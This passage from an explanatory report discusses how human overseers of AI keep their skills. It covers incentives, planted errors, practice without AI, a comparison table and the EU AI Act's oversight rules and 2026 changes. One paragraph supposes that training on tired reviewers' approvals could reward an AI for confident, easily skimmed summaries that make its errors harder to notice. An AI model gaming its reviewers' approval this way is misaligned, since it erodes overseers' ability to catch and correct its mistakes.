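Some of the proposals concern an overseer's incentives. They would remove targets for the volume of work and bar people from overseeing outputs whose approval benefits them. These changes would help with standing, which an overseer needs in addition to being able to notice and explain errors. Overseers would lose less by reporting an error, though the changes would not teach them to spot one.

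Employers could also monitor how people review. If a reviewer spends less and less time on each case while approving just as many, they may have stopped paying attention. But they may also have become quicker, or the AI may have improved. Employers can't tell which from the timings alone, but they could plant errors and see whether the reviewer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who knew they were being timed could also leave a case open while doing something else.

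Mitchell and colleagues give a further reason to act early. Companies often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward the system for writing confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make later errors harder to notice. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and haven't measured it.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. In the small experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with agents made no detectable difference, so the result does not support the hope that people will learn to check agents simply by using them.

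### Comparing the methods

Effective oversight can mean taking over from a failing system or catching its errors. Gaube and colleagues describe a third form, synergy, in which people and the AI together do better than either alone. The methods prepare people for these three forms to different degrees.

| Method | Main cost | What people practise | How closely the cases resemble real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
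| Three landings in 90 days | Low for most pilots, who make them at work | Handling the aircraft | Hardly at all, except in the session for pilots whose 90 days have run out |
| Minimum shifts at a reactor | About a tenth of a full-time job | Following how the plant normally behaves | Hardly at all on a quiet shift |
| Reactor exercises | Simulators, instructors and time away from work | Diagnosing faults and taking over | Closely, for faults on the list |
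| Planted errors | Making, tracking and removing them | Noticing errors | As closely as the person planting them can manage |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Doing some of the work twice | The task itself, then comparing two answers | The cases are real, but most contain no AI error |
| Periods without AI | Slower work | The task itself | The cases are real, but there are no AI errors to catch |
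| Rotation and breaks | More staff, and time to hand over | Little directly, since the aim is to keep people alert | Not applicable |

Periods without AI are the most obvious remedy for lost practice, but they give people no experience of the mistakes an AI makes. A doctor who reads scans alone practises finding disease, which should help if the software goes down, but gets less practice at disagreeing with software that has marked a scan as clear with high confidence. Planting errors in the AI's output gives that practice, but a person can learn to recognise those errors without being able to do the whole task. An organisation that needs people both to take over from the AI and to catch its errors would therefore do better to combine the two methods than to rely on one.

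Gan and Gan suggest adapting three parts of the reactor rules to AI: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. In a software team, each reviewer might check a few changes a week without AI and take a test twice a year. The team would base the number of changes on how many errors its reviewers must be able to find, and would increase it if their test scores fell. It would use the reserve calculation described earlier to decide how far above that requirement to stay. Nobody has yet shown that a scheme like this maintains reviewers' skill, or what it would cost.

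A small firm would struggle to build a good test but could share one with others in the same trade. The shared test would cover general expertise well but would barely test how well people know their own clients or code. The firm would still have to plant some errors itself to check that knowledge.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The law divides the responsibility between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it.

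Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text of that part of the law as amended in 2026, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. The article also covers awareness of automation bias.

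The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

As Gan and Gan point out, the two articles don't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they could manage without it. A deployer arguably breaks the law by keeping an overseer who has lost the necessary competence. But the articles set no minimum amount of practice and no regular test, so an inspector would have trouble showing that the competence had gone. A reactor inspector, by contrast, could look at the operator's shifts and latest test results.

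Article 14 does allow the methods described here, though the articles do not require them. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. A provider could make the system hide its answer until the overseer has recorded their own, and could tell deployers to schedule work without AI.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the law doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also examines how hard it would be to enforce a requirement about awareness of the bias. A provider can warn overseers about automation bias in the manual, but it can't control whether a hospital gives them only two minutes per case.

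For remote biometric identification, the law goes further and requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person caught half of the false matches and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 75%. The gain would be smaller if both had lost the same skill and tended to miss the same cases.

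Providers and deployers of AI originally had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to make informed decisions about AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) relaxed this to a duty to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, partly because the stricter duty burdened small firms. The change matters less for overseers than it may seem, because AI literacy is knowledge of the technology, and an overseer could have plenty of it while forgetting how to do the accounts.

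The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the law, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I.

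The delay occurred partly because European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for writing the technical standards. The law presumes that a system meeting these standards complies with the corresponding requirements, so a standard on oversight could describe tests or practice that the articles leave out. By October 2026 the bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality, and were still working on the rest.
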